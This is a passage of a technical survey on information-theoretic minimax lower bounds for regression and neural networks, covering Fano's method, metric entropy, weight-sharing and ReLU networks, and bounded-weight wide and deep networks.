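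If the packing contains all 2ᵐ sums, the bound stays of order σ²/n however large m is, because two sums that differ in one sign are only 2τ apart and δ can therefore be at most τ. Fano's method needs a smaller collection of sums in which any two sign strings differ in many places.

The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, a result from the theory of error-correcting codes, guarantees that such a collection exists. One common version gives at least e^(m/8) strings of m signs, any two of which differ in at least m/4 places. We can build such a collection by choosing any string, deleting every string that differs from it in fewer than m/4 places, and repeating with the strings that remain. The number of places in which a random string differs from a fixed one has the same distribution as the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at most m/4 heads is no more than e^(−m/8), so each round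 deletes at most that fraction of all the strings, and at least e^(m/8) rounds are possible. For m = 100, this gives about 268,000 strings, any two of which differ in at least 25 places.

Each difference in sign adds 4τ² to the squared distance between two sums, so the chosen sums are at least τ√m apart and we can take δ² = mτ²/4. Each sum is at distance τ√m from the zero function, so I ≤ nmτ²/(2σ²). Since log M is at least m/8, the best choice of τ gives a lower bound of about mσ²/(64n) when m is large. For the 100 tent functions on an interval, the bound is 1.4σ²/n, compared with 6.25σ²/n from Assouad's method. Because its bound is weaker, Fano's method is useful mainly when the error does not split into separate parts.

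*Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) avoids the lemma by counting a guess as correct if it is close to the truth, for example if fewer than a quarter of its signs are wrong. The term log M in Fano's inequality then becomes log(M/N), where N is the largest number of candidates that are close to any one guess. All 2ᵐ strings can now serve as candidates, which leaves only N to calculate. The paper also extends the inequality to a continuum of candidates, using volumes in place of counts.

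Scarlett and Cevher use this version to bound the error in a linear model with p inputs, of which at most k have a nonzero weight. When the inputs have an average squared size of one and k is small compared with p, the lower bound on the squared error in the weights is about σ²k·log(p/k)/(32n). For 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, this is 2.2σ²/n. The factor log(p/k), here 6.9, reflects the difficulty of finding out which ten inputs matter, and a bound based only on the number of nonzero weights would leave it out. The first known proof of this bound showed that a suitable packing exists by drawing one at random and applying a concentration inequality for matrices, whereas the newer proof needs only elementary counting.

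### Covering the whole class

I. A. Ibragimov and R. Z. Has'minskii brought Fano's inequality into statistics in 1977 and 1978, when they used it to find minimax rates for classes of functions. From 1983, following Lucien Birgé, statisticians mostly used the local form, which replaces the mutual information with the largest KL divergence between two candidates in a small set. They then had to construct a suitable set for each new class of functions.

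Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, showed that for large classes the construction is unnecessary. Their proof uses only the size of the class, measured by its metric entropy. A cover at accuracy ε is a finite set of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. The metric entropy is log N(ε), where N(ε) is the smallest number of functions in such a cover.

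The smallest cover at accuracy ε is no larger than the largest packing at distance ε and no smaller than the largest packing at distance just over 2ε, so either size can be used to find rates. For example, take the constant functions with values between −1 and 1, and let ε = 0.15. The smallest cover has seven functions, the largest packing at distance 0.15 has fourteen, and the largest packing at distance 0.3 has seven.

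To bound the mutual information, Yang and Barron take Q to be the equal mixture of the data distributions of all N functions in a cover. Suppose fⱼ is a candidate and g is the closest function in the cover. The mixture contains the distribution of g with weight 1/N, so its density is at least 1/N times that of g. Using Q in place of g's own distribution therefore adds at most log N to the KL divergence, and

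I ≤ log N(ε) + nε²/(2σ²).

The covering bound does not involve the diameter of the set of candidates, so it can be much smaller than the largest pairwise KL divergence when the packing is spread over the whole class. Suppose the metric entropy is exactly 1/ε, σ = 1, n = 10,000, and the farthest candidates are at distance 1 from each other. The largest pairwise KL divergence is then 5,000. The covering bound is smallest at ε = 0.046, where it is about 32.

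Fano's inequality gives an error probability of at least one half if the packing has log M ≥ 2(32.3 + 0.7) = 66. If the packing entropy is also the reciprocal of the distance, a packing at distance 0.015 is large enough, and the minimax risk is at least 0.000029. Raising n by a factor of eight roughly halves both distances, so the squared error falls like n^(−2/3).

Yang and Barron took this bound on I from the theory of data compression, where the same mixture measures how many extra bits a code needs when the true distribution is unknown. They also used it to prove an upper bound. Their estimator starts with equal weight on every function in the cover, updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each example, and uses the weighted mixture to predict the distribution of the next example. The KL errors of the n predictions add up to the divergence between the true distribution of the data and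 the mixture, which is at most log N(ε) + nε²/(2σ²). The average of the n predicted distributions therefore has a KL error of at most 1/n times this sum. To get a regression function, they take the mean of the normal distribution closest to the averaged distribution at each input.

This estimator is computationally infeasible for all but very small networks. If the metric entropy is 100·log(1/ε), a cover at accuracy ε = 0.1 has 10¹⁰⁰ members.

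### The balance equation

The bound on the information has two terms. A finer cover increases log N(ε) and reduces nε²/(2σ²). Setting them equal and ignoring the factor of two gives the balance equation,

log N(ε) = nε²/σ².

Yang and Barron prove that the solution ε² is the minimax rate for regression with Gaussian noise when the functions are bounded by a common constant and the class is rich, meaning that halving ε multiplies the metric entropy by at least some fixed factor greater than one. Rinaldo and Ali (2015), in *Topics in High-dimensional Statistics 2*, call the equation for ε the Le Cam equation, after Le Cam's earlier work on estimation and entropy.

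Three growth rates of metric entropy matter for neural networks. Metric entropy typically grows like W·log(1/ε) for networks with a fixed number W of weights, like ε^(−2) for wide networks whose total weight is bounded, and like ε^(−d/s) for functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives. The last two columns of the table use σ = 1, W = 100, d = 10 and s = 1, with all other constants set to one.

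| Metric entropy at accuracy ε | Squared error ε² | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W·log(1/ε), balance equation | of order (Wσ²/n)·log(n/(Wσ²)) | 0.020 | 0.00039 |
| W·log(1/ε), local argument | Wσ²/n | 0.010 | 0.00010 |
| ε^(−2) | σ/√n | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| ε^(−d/s) | (σ²/n)^(2s/(2s+d)) | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The equation explains how errors of order 1/n and 1/√n can both be minimax rates. The derivation is the same, but the classes differ in size. When the number of bits needed to describe a function in the class grows as ε^(−2), halving ε quadruples that number, so more examples are needed both to determine the extra bits and to reach the finer precision. In the last row, the description grows so fast that cutting the squared error tenfold takes a million times as many examples, an instance of the curse of dimensionality.

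A single class may follow different rows of the table at different accuracies. At ε = 0.1, 100·log(1/ε) is larger than ε^(−2), but it is smaller for ε below about 0.05. A class with a fixed number of bounded weights therefore cannot keep an entropy of ε^(−2) as ε tends to zero, and a lower bound of order 1/√n for such a class can hold only up to a certain sample size. The second and third rows meet at n = W² = 10,000 and separate after that.

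### Removing the logarithm

A class with metric entropy W·log(1/ε) is not rich in Yang and Barron's sense, because halving ε only adds W·log 2 to the entropy, and the ratio of the new entropy to the old tends to 1 as ε shrinks. Their upper bound then falls like log(n)/n, while their lower bound falls faster than 1/n. Scarlett and Cevher accordingly describe the covering argument as mainly useful for classes that cannot be described by finitely many parameters, and the local argument as usually better for those that can.

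Yang and Barron also show how to get a local packing from the sizes of packings of the whole class. Every function in the largest packing at distance ε/2 lies within ε of some function in the largest packing at distance ε, since otherwise the coarser packing would have room for another member. If the finer packing is K times as large and each of its functions is assigned to the nearest one in the coarser packing, some function in the coarser packing receives at least K of them. The ball of radius ε around that function therefore contains K candidates at least ε/2 apart.

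When the largest packing at distance ε has (1/ε)ᵂ members, K is 2ᵂ. The linear layer is an example, with 2ᵂ candidates at distance 2δ in a ball of radius 4δ. The information is at most nε²/(2σ²), and log K is W·log 2, which does not depend on ε. Balancing the two gives a squared error of order Wσ²/n, with no logarithmic factor. For an entropy of ε^(−2), the same subtraction gives 4ε^(−2) − ε^(−2) = 3ε^(−2). This grows at the same rate as the entropy itself, so a local argument changes only the constant.

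The subtraction requires accurate bounds on the entropy. If the only known bounds are ½W·log(1/ε) and W·log(1/ε), the entropy could be nearly the same at ε/2 and ε for a particular ε. Proofs for networks therefore often build a local packing directly.

The matching upper bound is harder to prove in this case. Birgé proved one in 1986 for classes in which every function has roughly the same number of distinguishable functions near it. Yang and Barron knew of no general result for finite-dimensional classes without this uniformity. Networks may well lack it, since some functions can be produced by far more weight settings, and have more kinds of neighbours, than others.

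According to *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Li and Neykov, 2026), Prasadan and Neykov solved the problem in 2025 for bounded star-shaped classes with Gaussian noise. A class is star-shaped if it has a member f₀ such that the straight line from f₀ to any other member stays inside the class. Networks with a fixed architecture and bounded weights form a star-shaped class with f₀ = 0, because shrinking the output weights and output bias shrinks the whole function. For bounded star-shaped classes, under conditions on how the functions vary, the minimax rate depends on the local entropy at the point in the class where it is largest. The local entropy of a given network class must still be computed, which is often the hard part.

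### Noise that is not Gaussian

All the mutual information bounds in this section use the KL formula for Gaussian noise. A theorem for practical use would ideally allow other kinds of noise. Li and Neykov assume only that the noise has mean zero and variance at most σ² at every input, so its distribution may vary with the input, and very large errors may be much more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

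In this problem, the minimax risk takes the worst case over both the target and the noise distribution, and Gaussian noise with variance σ² is one of the permitted distributions. Allowing more noise distributions, like allowing more targets, cannot reduce the worst-case risk, so any lower bound proved for Gaussian noise also holds for the full class of distributions.

Li and Neykov prove that allowing more kinds of noise raises the minimax risk above the Gaussian bound by at most a constant factor for star-shaped classes in which the squared difference between two functions rarely takes extreme values. Bounded functions meet this condition. Their estimator searches through a tree of packings, each level finer than the last, and attains the same rate as the best estimator under Gaussian noise. As with Yang and Barron's estimator, the levels can contain exponentially many functions.

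The analysis also covers an adversary who inspects the clean data and replaces a fraction q of the examples with anything. The error then contains a term of order qσ² that does not shrink as n grows. With 1% of the examples corrupted and σ = 1, no estimator can guarantee a squared error much below the order of 0.01, however many examples it has. If the noise and the differences between functions have tails as light as a Gaussian's, the unavoidable term falls to order q², up to logarithmic factors.

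The argument from Gaussian noise works only if the permitted noise includes the Gaussian distribution. Kim's slides give an example where it fails. If the observations are uniformly distributed between θ and θ + 1, the smallest observation estimates θ with a squared error of order 1/n². With 100 observations, that error is about 0.0002, compared with about 0.0008 for the sample mean minus one half. The distribution's sharp edge at θ makes this faster rate possible. A lower bound of order 1/n proved for Gaussian noise is therefore false for this problem.

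## Lower bounds for networks with a fixed number of weights

For a linear layer with m weights, Fano's method gives a lower bound proportional to mσ²/n. Parameter counting extends this to any model by multiplying the number of unknown weights by σ² and dividing by n. The rule is less obvious for networks, because convolutional and recurrent networks use the same weight in many places, and several weights in a ReLU network may affect the output only through a single combined quantity.

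### Linear networks that reuse weights

Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?*, proved upper and lower bounds for three networks with linear units, which output their weighted sum even when it is negative. (The 2018 version covered only convolutional networks, and a later extension added the recurrent one.)

The first network is a convolutional filter with average pooling. The filter has m weights and slides along an input of d numbers, s places at a time, where s is the stride. At each stop it computes a weighted sum of the m numbers it covers, and the network outputs the total of these sums. The second network has learned pooling: it multiplies the sum at each stop by another unknown weight before adding, which introduces about d/s more weights. The third is a recurrent network that reads L inputs of d numbers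 each, one after another. It keeps r hidden numbers and updates them at every step by

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ,

where A contains r² unknown weights and B contains rd. Its output is the sum of the final hidden numbers.

The table gives the bounds up to constant factors. The upper bounds come from least squares.

| Network | Unknown weights | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | m | √(σ²m/n) | √(σ²m·log(d)/n) |
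| Learned pooling | about m + d/s | √(σ²(m + d/s)/n) | √(σ²·min(d, m + dm/s²)·log(d)/n) |
| Recurrent | rd + r² | √(σ²·min(rd, Ld)/n) | √(σ²(d + L)·min(r, d)·log(Ld)/n) |

These bounds fall like 1/√n because Du and colleagues measure error by the root mean square. Squaring them gives lower bounds on the average squared estimation error that fall like 1/n, since the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

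For average pooling, the bounds match up to the logarithm. For learned pooling, they match when the stride is at least a constant fraction of the filter length. With 1,000 inputs, a filter of 10 weights and a stride of 10, the number of unknowns is 110 in both bounds, compared with 1,000 for an unrestricted linear predictor. But with 1,024 inputs, a filter of 64 and a stride of 8, the number is 192 in the lower bound and 1,024 in the upper bound, so it remains open whether weight sharing helps at all. The recurrent bounds match when r is at most of order L and L is at most of order d. With d = 50, L = 20 and r = 5, the number of unknowns is 250 in the lower bound and 350 in the upper bound.

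The lower bounds assume standard Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise. The upper bounds allow other light-tailed inputs and noise, provided that the inputs vary by a comparable amount in every direction. The upper bounds also require n to exceed the relevant count by logarithmic factors, but they do not depend on how large the weights are.

### Free segments

Each of the three networks computes a linear function of its input, so learning it is linear regression with a restricted set of coefficients. For example, take a filter of four weights with stride two on eight inputs. Under average pooling the eight coefficients are

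w₁, w₂, w₁ + w₃, w₂ + w₄, w₁ + w₃, w₂ + w₄, w₃, w₄.

The last four coefficients depend on the others, but the first four can take any values, since we can choose w₁ and w₂ first and then adjust w₃ and w₄. Du and colleagues call a group of coefficients that can take any values a free segment. The learner has to estimate at least as many independent numbers as there are coefficients in the free segment.

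Learned pooling gives two free segments. If only the first pooling weight is nonzero, the first m coefficients are the filter. If only the first filter weight is nonzero, the coefficients at the start of each stop are the pooling weights. Each segment gives a bound, and the larger segment has at least half as many coefficients as the two combined. In the recurrent network, suppose A is diagonal with distinct entries. The coefficients for the last min(r, L) steps can then be set to any values by choosing B, so min(rd, Ld) coefficients are free.

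The proof fills a free segment with binary strings that differ in many places and applies Fano's method. It is incomplete because it shows that the candidates are far apart, but not that they are close enough to be hard to tell apart using the data. Changing the free coefficients also changes the other coefficients. For instance, when the stride equals the filter length, the first m coefficients recur at every position of the filter, which increases the distance between candidates.

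The lower bounds are still correct. In each network, fixing some weights makes the coefficients linear in the others, so the class contains a linear space whose dimension is the number of free weights. On that space the task is ordinary linear regression, where the minimax risk is at least σ²/n times the dimension.

The upper bound comes from an inequality for least squares, in which the squared distance between the fitted and true functions is at most a noise term proportional to the distance itself. Dividing both sides by the distance bounds it by order √(σ²m/n), so the squared error is of order 1/n. Many generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error, skip this division and give 1/√n for the squared error. Du and colleagues point out that, under these bounds, reaching a root mean square error of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ examples instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, this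 is 10,000 examples instead of 100, ignoring constants.

The argument needs the distance between two networks on the training inputs to agree with their distance on new inputs, for all pairs of networks at once. Du and colleagues report that this condition fails for ReLU units at every finite n, and they left that case open. Two ReLU networks can agree at every training input and differ between those inputs.

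### A packing around one ReLU network

A ReLU network also has free segments, but the easy ones are in the last layer. If the hidden weights are fixed, the output is linear in the last-layer weights, which gives a lower bound of order σ²w/n for width w. But a network with L layers has about Lw² weights, and most of them affect the output through later ReLU units.

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, derive a lower bound that accounts for all the network's weights. Their targets are networks of depth L and width w on a circle, so the input is a single angle. The norms of the layers' weights sum to at most R. The lower bound is of order σ²Lw²/n, which the paper writes as Lw²R²/n because it assumes that σ² is comparable to R².

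The proof starts from one reference network and moves every weight up or down by a small amount δ. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma gives exponentially many sign patterns, any two of which differ in many places. The proof assumes that the squared distance between two of the resulting functions is proportional to δ² times the number of differing signs. Fano's method then gives a lower bound of σ²/n per weight, up to a constant. The paper justifies the assumption by calling the reference network generic, meaning that nearby weight settings give different functions except in rare degenerate cases.

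That justification fails for every ReLU network. Take the single unit a·max(0, wx + b) with a = w = b = 1. Raising w and b by δ and lowering a by δ gives

(1 − δ)(1 + δ)·max(0, x + 1).

Lowering w and b and raising a gives exactly the same function as raising w and b and lowering a. The two sign patterns differ in all three places, but the squared distance between the functions is zero because the two settings differ only by a rescaling. Every hidden unit allows such a rescaling, however small δ is.

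### What survives without the rescalings

We repair this by holding one weight per hidden unit fixed and perturbing the others. With S weights and H hidden units, this leaves S − H directions. We then need a reference network at which moving the weights along each of these directions changes the function independently of the others.

The functional dimension of a network is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter its function. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) showed in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that this number depends on the weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that its largest value is S − H whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. This excludes one-dimensional inputs such as an angle. The lower bound of Deng and colleagues, about σ²(S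 − H)/n for large n, covers such inputs but still requires at least two units in each hidden layer.

Removing the rescalings therefore does not change the order Lw². With one input and five hidden layers of 100 units, the count falls from S = 40,701 to S − H = 40,201, just over 1%. The reduction is proportionally larger in narrow networks. With two units per layer, the count falls from 31 to 21.

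The word "generic" is still misleading, because Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of weight settings where no unit is superfluous, yet the weights can move in extra directions without changing the function. A randomly chosen reference network could fall into such a set. In the experiments of *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, the chance that a randomly initialised network has no extra freedom fell towards zero as depth grew and rose towards one as width and input dimension grew, so a deep network with one input is an unfavourable case. The lower bound is unaffected, because a worst-case argument needs only one suitable reference network.

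A more serious problem is the sample size at which the bound starts to apply. Very close to a suitable network, the function is nearly linear in the remaining S − H weights, and learning it resembles linear regression with that many unknowns. How close the weights must be depends on the network, so the theorem of Deng and colleagues fixes the architecture and lets n tend to infinity. Ganguli and Constantinescu instead state their bound for all n above L²w²·log(Lw), with the same constant for every network.

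This stronger statement cannot hold for every R. The norm of a layer is at least its steepest slope, and slopes multiply when layers are composed. If L layers share a total norm of R, the slope of the whole network is at most (R/L)ᴸ. For R = 10 and L = 20, this bound is less than one in a million, so every function in the class is almost constant. Averaging the training outputs then gives a risk of about σ²/n for any n up to a trillion. For w = 100, that is 200,000 times smaller than Lw²σ²/n. The limit R has to grow at least in proportion to the depth for the number of weights to matter at ordinary sample sizes.

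The upper bound of Ganguli and Constantinescu is of order σ²L²w²/n up to logarithms, a factor L above the lower bound. It relies on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the networks can label in every possible way. For deep ReLU networks this dimension can grow like the number of weights times the depth, but the known networks that reach this rate need weights that grow with depth, so the norm limit excludes these networks. Ganguli and Constantinescu conjecture that the lower bound has the right dependence on L.

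The upper bound of Deng and colleagues, of order (S − H)·log(n)/n, seems to settle the matter, but a second term accompanies log(n). If all weights are at most B in size, that term includes

(L + 2)·log(2B) + L·log(w),

so it grows in proportion to depth. With five hidden layers of 100 units and B = 1, it is about 28, while log(n) at a million examples is about 14. The extra factor of L disappears only when n is exponentially large in L.

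### Comparison with neural tangent kernel regression

When a very wide network starts from the standard initial weights, gradient descent barely moves the weights. In the limit of infinite width, training becomes kernel ridge regression, a penalised form of linear regression with fixed features, and its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. On the circle, this kernel's penalty on a wave grows with the square of the frequency, and the same is true for the kernels of deeper networks.

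Ganguli and Constantinescu compare kernel regression with their minimax bounds on a sawtooth target. Two ReLU units can compute a tent function, and composing it with itself L times gives a sawtooth with 2ᴸ⁻¹ peaks, which a network of depth L and width two can therefore represent. They conclude that kernel regression needs at least on the order of 4ᴸ/ε² examples to reach a root mean square error of ε, while the best estimator for the class needs at most on the order of L⁴/ε². For L = 12, ignoring constants, 4ᴸ is about 17 million and L⁴ about 21,000.

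The derivation of 4ᴸ is invalid. It takes a minimax bound over all functions whose kernel penalty is at most that of the sawtooth and applies it to the sawtooth itself. A minimax bound implies only that some function in the set is hard to learn. If the step were valid, the bound would apply to every estimator, including the one that needs only L⁴/ε² examples.

A rough count suggests that the sample size required for ridge regression with this kernel grows as a smaller exponential, of order 2ᴸσ²/ε². The method shrinks high frequencies more than low ones, so keeping the sawtooth's main frequency, 2ᴸ⁻¹, means keeping all the lower ones too. That makes about 2ᴸ coefficients, each of which adds about σ²/n to the squared error. Since 2ᴸ exceeds L⁴ only beyond L = 16, the network class has no advantage in this comparison at L = 12.

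The experiments could not test the sawtooth result, because gradient-based training failed on the sawtooth functions. For L of at least 5, every run ended with a test error near 1/12, the same as predicting the mean. The paper instead used parities, where the inputs are lists of signs and the target is the product of a few of them. With 30 inputs, a product of four signs and 10,000 examples, the kernel method had a test error of about 1, no better than always predicting zero. A trained network with one hidden layer of 512 units had an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The kernel method does badly here because of the number of inputs, so the result does not confirm a gap that grows with depth. On slow cosine waves, the kernel method did as well as the network or better at large n. At 5,000 examples its error was near 10⁻¹¹, against 10⁻⁷ for the network.

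### Classification

Yang and Honorio (2020), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Feed-Forward Fully-Connected Deep Networks*, study binary classification by networks with p inputs and L hidden layers. They state that exact recovery of the weights requires on the order of L·r·log(r) + p examples, where r measures the rank of the weight matrices. For the classifier's excess error, meaning its error rate above that of the true model, the requirement is on the order of r·log(r) + p examples.

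Their construction generates data by running the network backwards, from label to input. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it multiplies an unknown vector of p numbers. Each layer then multiplies the vector by a weight matrix and adds Gaussian noise. The final vector is the input the learner sees. All layers have width p and linear activation. Each weight matrix reorders the first r entries and shrinks the remaining p − r by a known factor. The only unknowns are the signs of the first vector's entries and the L reorderings, which gives 2ᵖ·(r!)ᴸ candidates.

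One example provides little information about them: the KL divergence between any two candidates is at most 2/σ² per example, whatever p, r and L are. Fano's inequality then implies that any method recovers the weights with probability at most one half if

n ≤ σ²(L·log(r!) + p·log 2 − log 4)/4.

With σ = 1, p = 100, r = 50 and L = 10, this threshold is 388 examples, though the matrices of such a network have 100,000 entries. The threshold is low because a reordering of r entries contains only about r·log(r) of information.

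Exact recovery is impossible at any sample size when L and r are at least 2. Several reorderings in a row amount to a single reordering, and the noise has the same distribution whichever reorderings the network uses, so many weight settings generate data with the same distribution. The bound for exact recovery is true but greatly understates the difficulty.

For prediction, only the combined reordering matters, so Yang and Honorio use the distance-based version of Fano's inequality, and their bound loses the factor L. In the same example, the threshold falls to 54 training examples. Below that threshold, every method has at least an even chance of an excess error above a stated amount, but their formula gives an amount of only about 10⁻⁶⁵ here. The theorem therefore does not rule out a practically perfect classifier with fewer than 54 training examples.

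## Lower bounds for wide networks whose weights are bounded in size

Parameter counting is uninformative when a network has many more weights than there are examples. With σ = 1, a million weights and n = 10,000 examples, the parametric rate is 100. Yet if the target's outputs stay between −1 and 1, always predicting zero gives a squared estimation error of at most 1. For these networks, theorists limit the total size of the weights instead of their number, and the resulting bounds fall like 1/√n.

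### Total weight in place of a weight count

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = c₁φ(θ₁·x − b₁) + … + cₘφ(θₘ·x − bₘ),

where the activation φ takes values between −1 and 1. Suppose that the absolute values of the outgoing weights cⱼ add up to v₁, and that the absolute values of the incoming weights of each unit add up to at most v₀. The width m can be anything.

Any wide network with bounded weights is close to a small one. To build the small network, we draw r units at random with replacement, choosing unit j with probability |cⱼ|/v₁, and give each drawn unit the outgoing weight v₁/r with the sign of cⱼ. The small network equals f on average, and its variance at any input is at most v₁²/r, so some choice of units gives a network within squared distance v₁²/r of f. When v₁ = 1, for example, 100 units can approximate a network of a million units with squared error at most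 0.01.

This is a reason to fit only r units, whatever the value of m. The approximation adds an error of v₁²/r, and estimating r units with d incoming weights each adds an error of order rd·log(n)/n. Ignoring constants, the sum of the two errors is smallest at r = v₁√(n/(d·log n)), where it equals 2v₁√(d·log(n)/n). With v₁ = 1 and d = 10, the best r is about 85 at a million examples, which gives a sum of 0.024, and about 162 at four million, which gives 0.012.

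The estimation error still has the parametric form, the number of weights divided by n, but the number of units worth fitting grows like √n, so the error shrinks like √n/n = 1/√n. With four times the data, it is worth fitting roughly twice as many units, and the squared error halves.

### Sine units and codes of constant weight

The calculation above gives an upper bound. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets* (Klusowski and Barron, 2017) proves that, for some activations and over a wide range of n and d, no learner can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and the activation φ(z) = √2·sin(πz).

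Their proof starts with units √2·sin(πθ·x) in which every entry of θ is a whole number. Under uniform inputs, the average square of each unit is 1, and the average product of two different units is 0. Squared distances between sums of such units are therefore sums of squared differences in the weights, as in linear regression with independent inputs. (The proof also counts θ and −θ as different units, though they give the same function with opposite signs. Keeping only vectors without negative entries removes the duplicates and costs nothing in the rate.)

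If v₀ is a whole number, at least (1 + d/v₀)^v₀ vectors have non-negative whole entries that add up to at most v₀. Each of these vectors except the zero vector gives one available unit. For d = 1,000 and v₀ = 2, the number of available units, p, is 501,500.

Each candidate function switches on exactly k of the p units and gives each one the outgoing weight v₁/k, so the weights add up to the full allowance v₁. A string of p zeros and ones, with k ones, records which units are on, and a set of such strings is called a constant-weight code. Klusowski and Barron use a lemma from work on sparse approximation. If p is at least 10 and k is at most p/10, there is such a code with at least √(p choose k) strings, any two of which differ in at least k/5 places. Here (p choose k) is the number of ways to pick k units out of p. Two strings with k ones each can differ in at most 2k places, so the squared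 distances between candidates lie between v₁²/(5k) and 2v₁²/k.

The rest is Fano's method. The number of candidates has a logarithm of at least (k/2)·log(p/k), which is at least (k/4)·log p when k ≤ √p. Every candidate is at a squared distance of v₁²/k from the zero function, so the data carry at most nv₁²/(2k) of information about which candidate is true. Ignoring the small term log 2, the logarithm is twice the information when

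k = 2v₁√(n/log p).

The minimax risk is then at least v₁²/(40k), or (v₁/80)·√(log(p)/n). Since log p is at least about v₀·log(1 + d/v₀), this is the theorem of Klusowski and Barron:

minimax risk ≥ c·√(v₀v₁²·log(1 + d/v₀)/n),

where c is a fixed constant.

For d = 1,000, v₀ = 2, v₁ = 1 and n = 10,000, the square root is 0.035. The explicit version of the argument, with 56 active units, gives a lower bound of about 0.00045, roughly 70 times the bound σ²/(16n) from two candidates.

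A less formal calculation explains the square root. With n examples, a learner can estimate one coefficient to within about σ/√n. When the learner must find the real coefficients among p possible ones, some of the p estimates will be large by chance, which raises the smallest detectable size to about t = σ√(log(p)/n). A bound of v₁ on the total size of the coefficients allows v₁/t coefficients of size t. If the learner misses all of them, the squared error is (v₁/t)·t² = v₁t, which is σv₁√(log(p)/n). The sparse linear model with k relevant inputs out of p has a lower bound of order σ²k·log(p/k)/n, and learning the wide network is the same problem with k growing like √n.

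### The condition that ties n to d

The requirement k ≤ √p limits the sample size. Klusowski and Barron write it as

(1 + d/v₀)^v₀ > c′·v₁²n/(v₀·log(1 + d/v₀)),

with another constant c′. The left side is the guaranteed number of units, so the theorem holds while n is below roughly that number times its own logarithm. The table sets c′ = v₁ = 1 and d = 1,000.

| v₀ | Available units, at least | Condition holds for n up to about |
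|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 3.1 million |
| 3 | 37 million | 650 million |

A small increase in v₀ greatly lengthens the range, and the condition hardly matters once v₀ is large compared with log n. When v₀ is larger than d, v₀ and d swap roles, so the bound becomes √(dv₁²·log(1 + v₀/d)/n) and the condition holds whenever d is large compared with log n.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. For activations with bounded values and slopes, Klusowski and Barron cite an upper bound that falls like n to the power −(1/2 + 1/(2(d + 1))). With ten inputs the power is −0.545. For any fixed d, the error eventually drops below any multiple of 1/√n. With 100 inputs and a million examples, though, the bound improves on the 1/√n rate by a factor of only 1.07.

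### From sines to steps and ReLU units

Few people train networks with sine units, but the lower bound also holds for any class that contains the sine networks. The curve √2·sin(πz) rises and falls a fixed number of times between −v₀ and v₀, and a sum of small steps can approximate it as closely as desired. Klusowski and Barron show that sign units, which output −1 or +1, can do so with a total weight of at most √2πv₀, or about 4.4v₀. Every sine network with outgoing weight v₁ is therefore a limit of sign networks with outgoing weight about 4.4v₀v₁, so the lower bound also holds for the class of sign networks.

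The drawback is clear when the bound is written in terms of the sign network's own weight limit, W = 4.4v₀v₁. The bound is then of order W√(log(1 + d/v₀)/(v₀n)). Rescaling the input of a sign unit doesn't change its output, so v₀ is no longer a property of the class, and the proof can use any value for it. Setting v₀ = 1 gives the largest bound, but over the shortest range of n.

Clipped-linear units, which output their input between −1 and 1 and stay flat outside, work in the same way, but the required weight grows like v₀²v₁. A clipped-linear unit is also the difference of two ReLU units and a constant,

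max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1,

so the bound carries over to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, biases and a weight limit a few times larger.

Klusowski and Barron also prove a version for Gaussian inputs, with Hermite polynomials as activations. The units are no longer exactly orthogonal, but their weight vectors have unit length and inner products of at most 0.9, so the correlation between two units is at most 0.9 to the power of the polynomial's degree. For 50 active units, the proof needs a polynomial of degree at least 51, which is very different from any activation in use.

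### Deep ReLU networks

Golestaneh and colleagues use the same codes for ReLU networks with L hidden layers, no biases and standard Gaussian inputs. Let W⁰ be the first weight matrix and W¹, …, Wᴸ the later ones. In each row of W⁰, the absolute weights add up to at most 1. All the absolute weights in the L later matrices together add up to at most v_s, so the average layer has a norm of v_s/L, where the norm of a layer is the sum of its absolute weights. The theorem is

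minimax risk ≥ c·σV·√(log(d)/n), with V = (v_s/L)ᴸ,

for d large enough. Neither the width nor the number of weights appears.

V is very sensitive to the layer norms. With L = 10, V is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if the average layer norm is 2 and about 0.001 if it is 1/2. If the average is exactly 1, V is 1 at any depth.

The proof avoids the difficulties of depth by choosing networks in which depth does nothing. Let the first hidden layer have d units and let W⁰ be the identity matrix, so that unit j outputs max(0, xⱼ). These outputs are never negative. If the later weights are also non-negative, every later unit receives a non-negative input and passes it on unchanged. The later matrices then simply multiply, and the network collapses to

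f(x) = w₁·max(0, x₁) + … + w_d·max(0, x_d),

where w is the product Wᴸ⋯W¹. The sum of the wⱼ is at most the product of the layer norms. For a given total v_s, that product is largest when all the layers have equal norms, which gives V.

The packing needs networks in which k of the wⱼ equal V/k and the rest are zero. The paper's example, which has three later matrices and two active units, does not quite supply them because it keeps the two units separate through every layer, with weights of 1/2. Each layer has norm 1, so V is 1, but the collapsed weights are 1/8 each and add up to only 1/4. In general, keeping k units separate this way loses a factor of kᴸ⁻¹, which would ruin the rate because k grows with n. Instead, W¹ can add the k active outputs into a single unit, with weights v_s/(Lk), and each later layer can multiply the result by v_s/L. The collapsed weights are then exactly V/k.

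### The distances between the candidates

The local form of Fano's method needs candidates that are all roughly equally far apart. Golestaneh and colleagues bound the smallest distance, then use a lemma of Yang and Barron to pass from a packing of the whole class to a local one. That lemma compares packing numbers at two distances, so a lower bound on the packing number alone is not enough. Here a direct calculation fills the gap.

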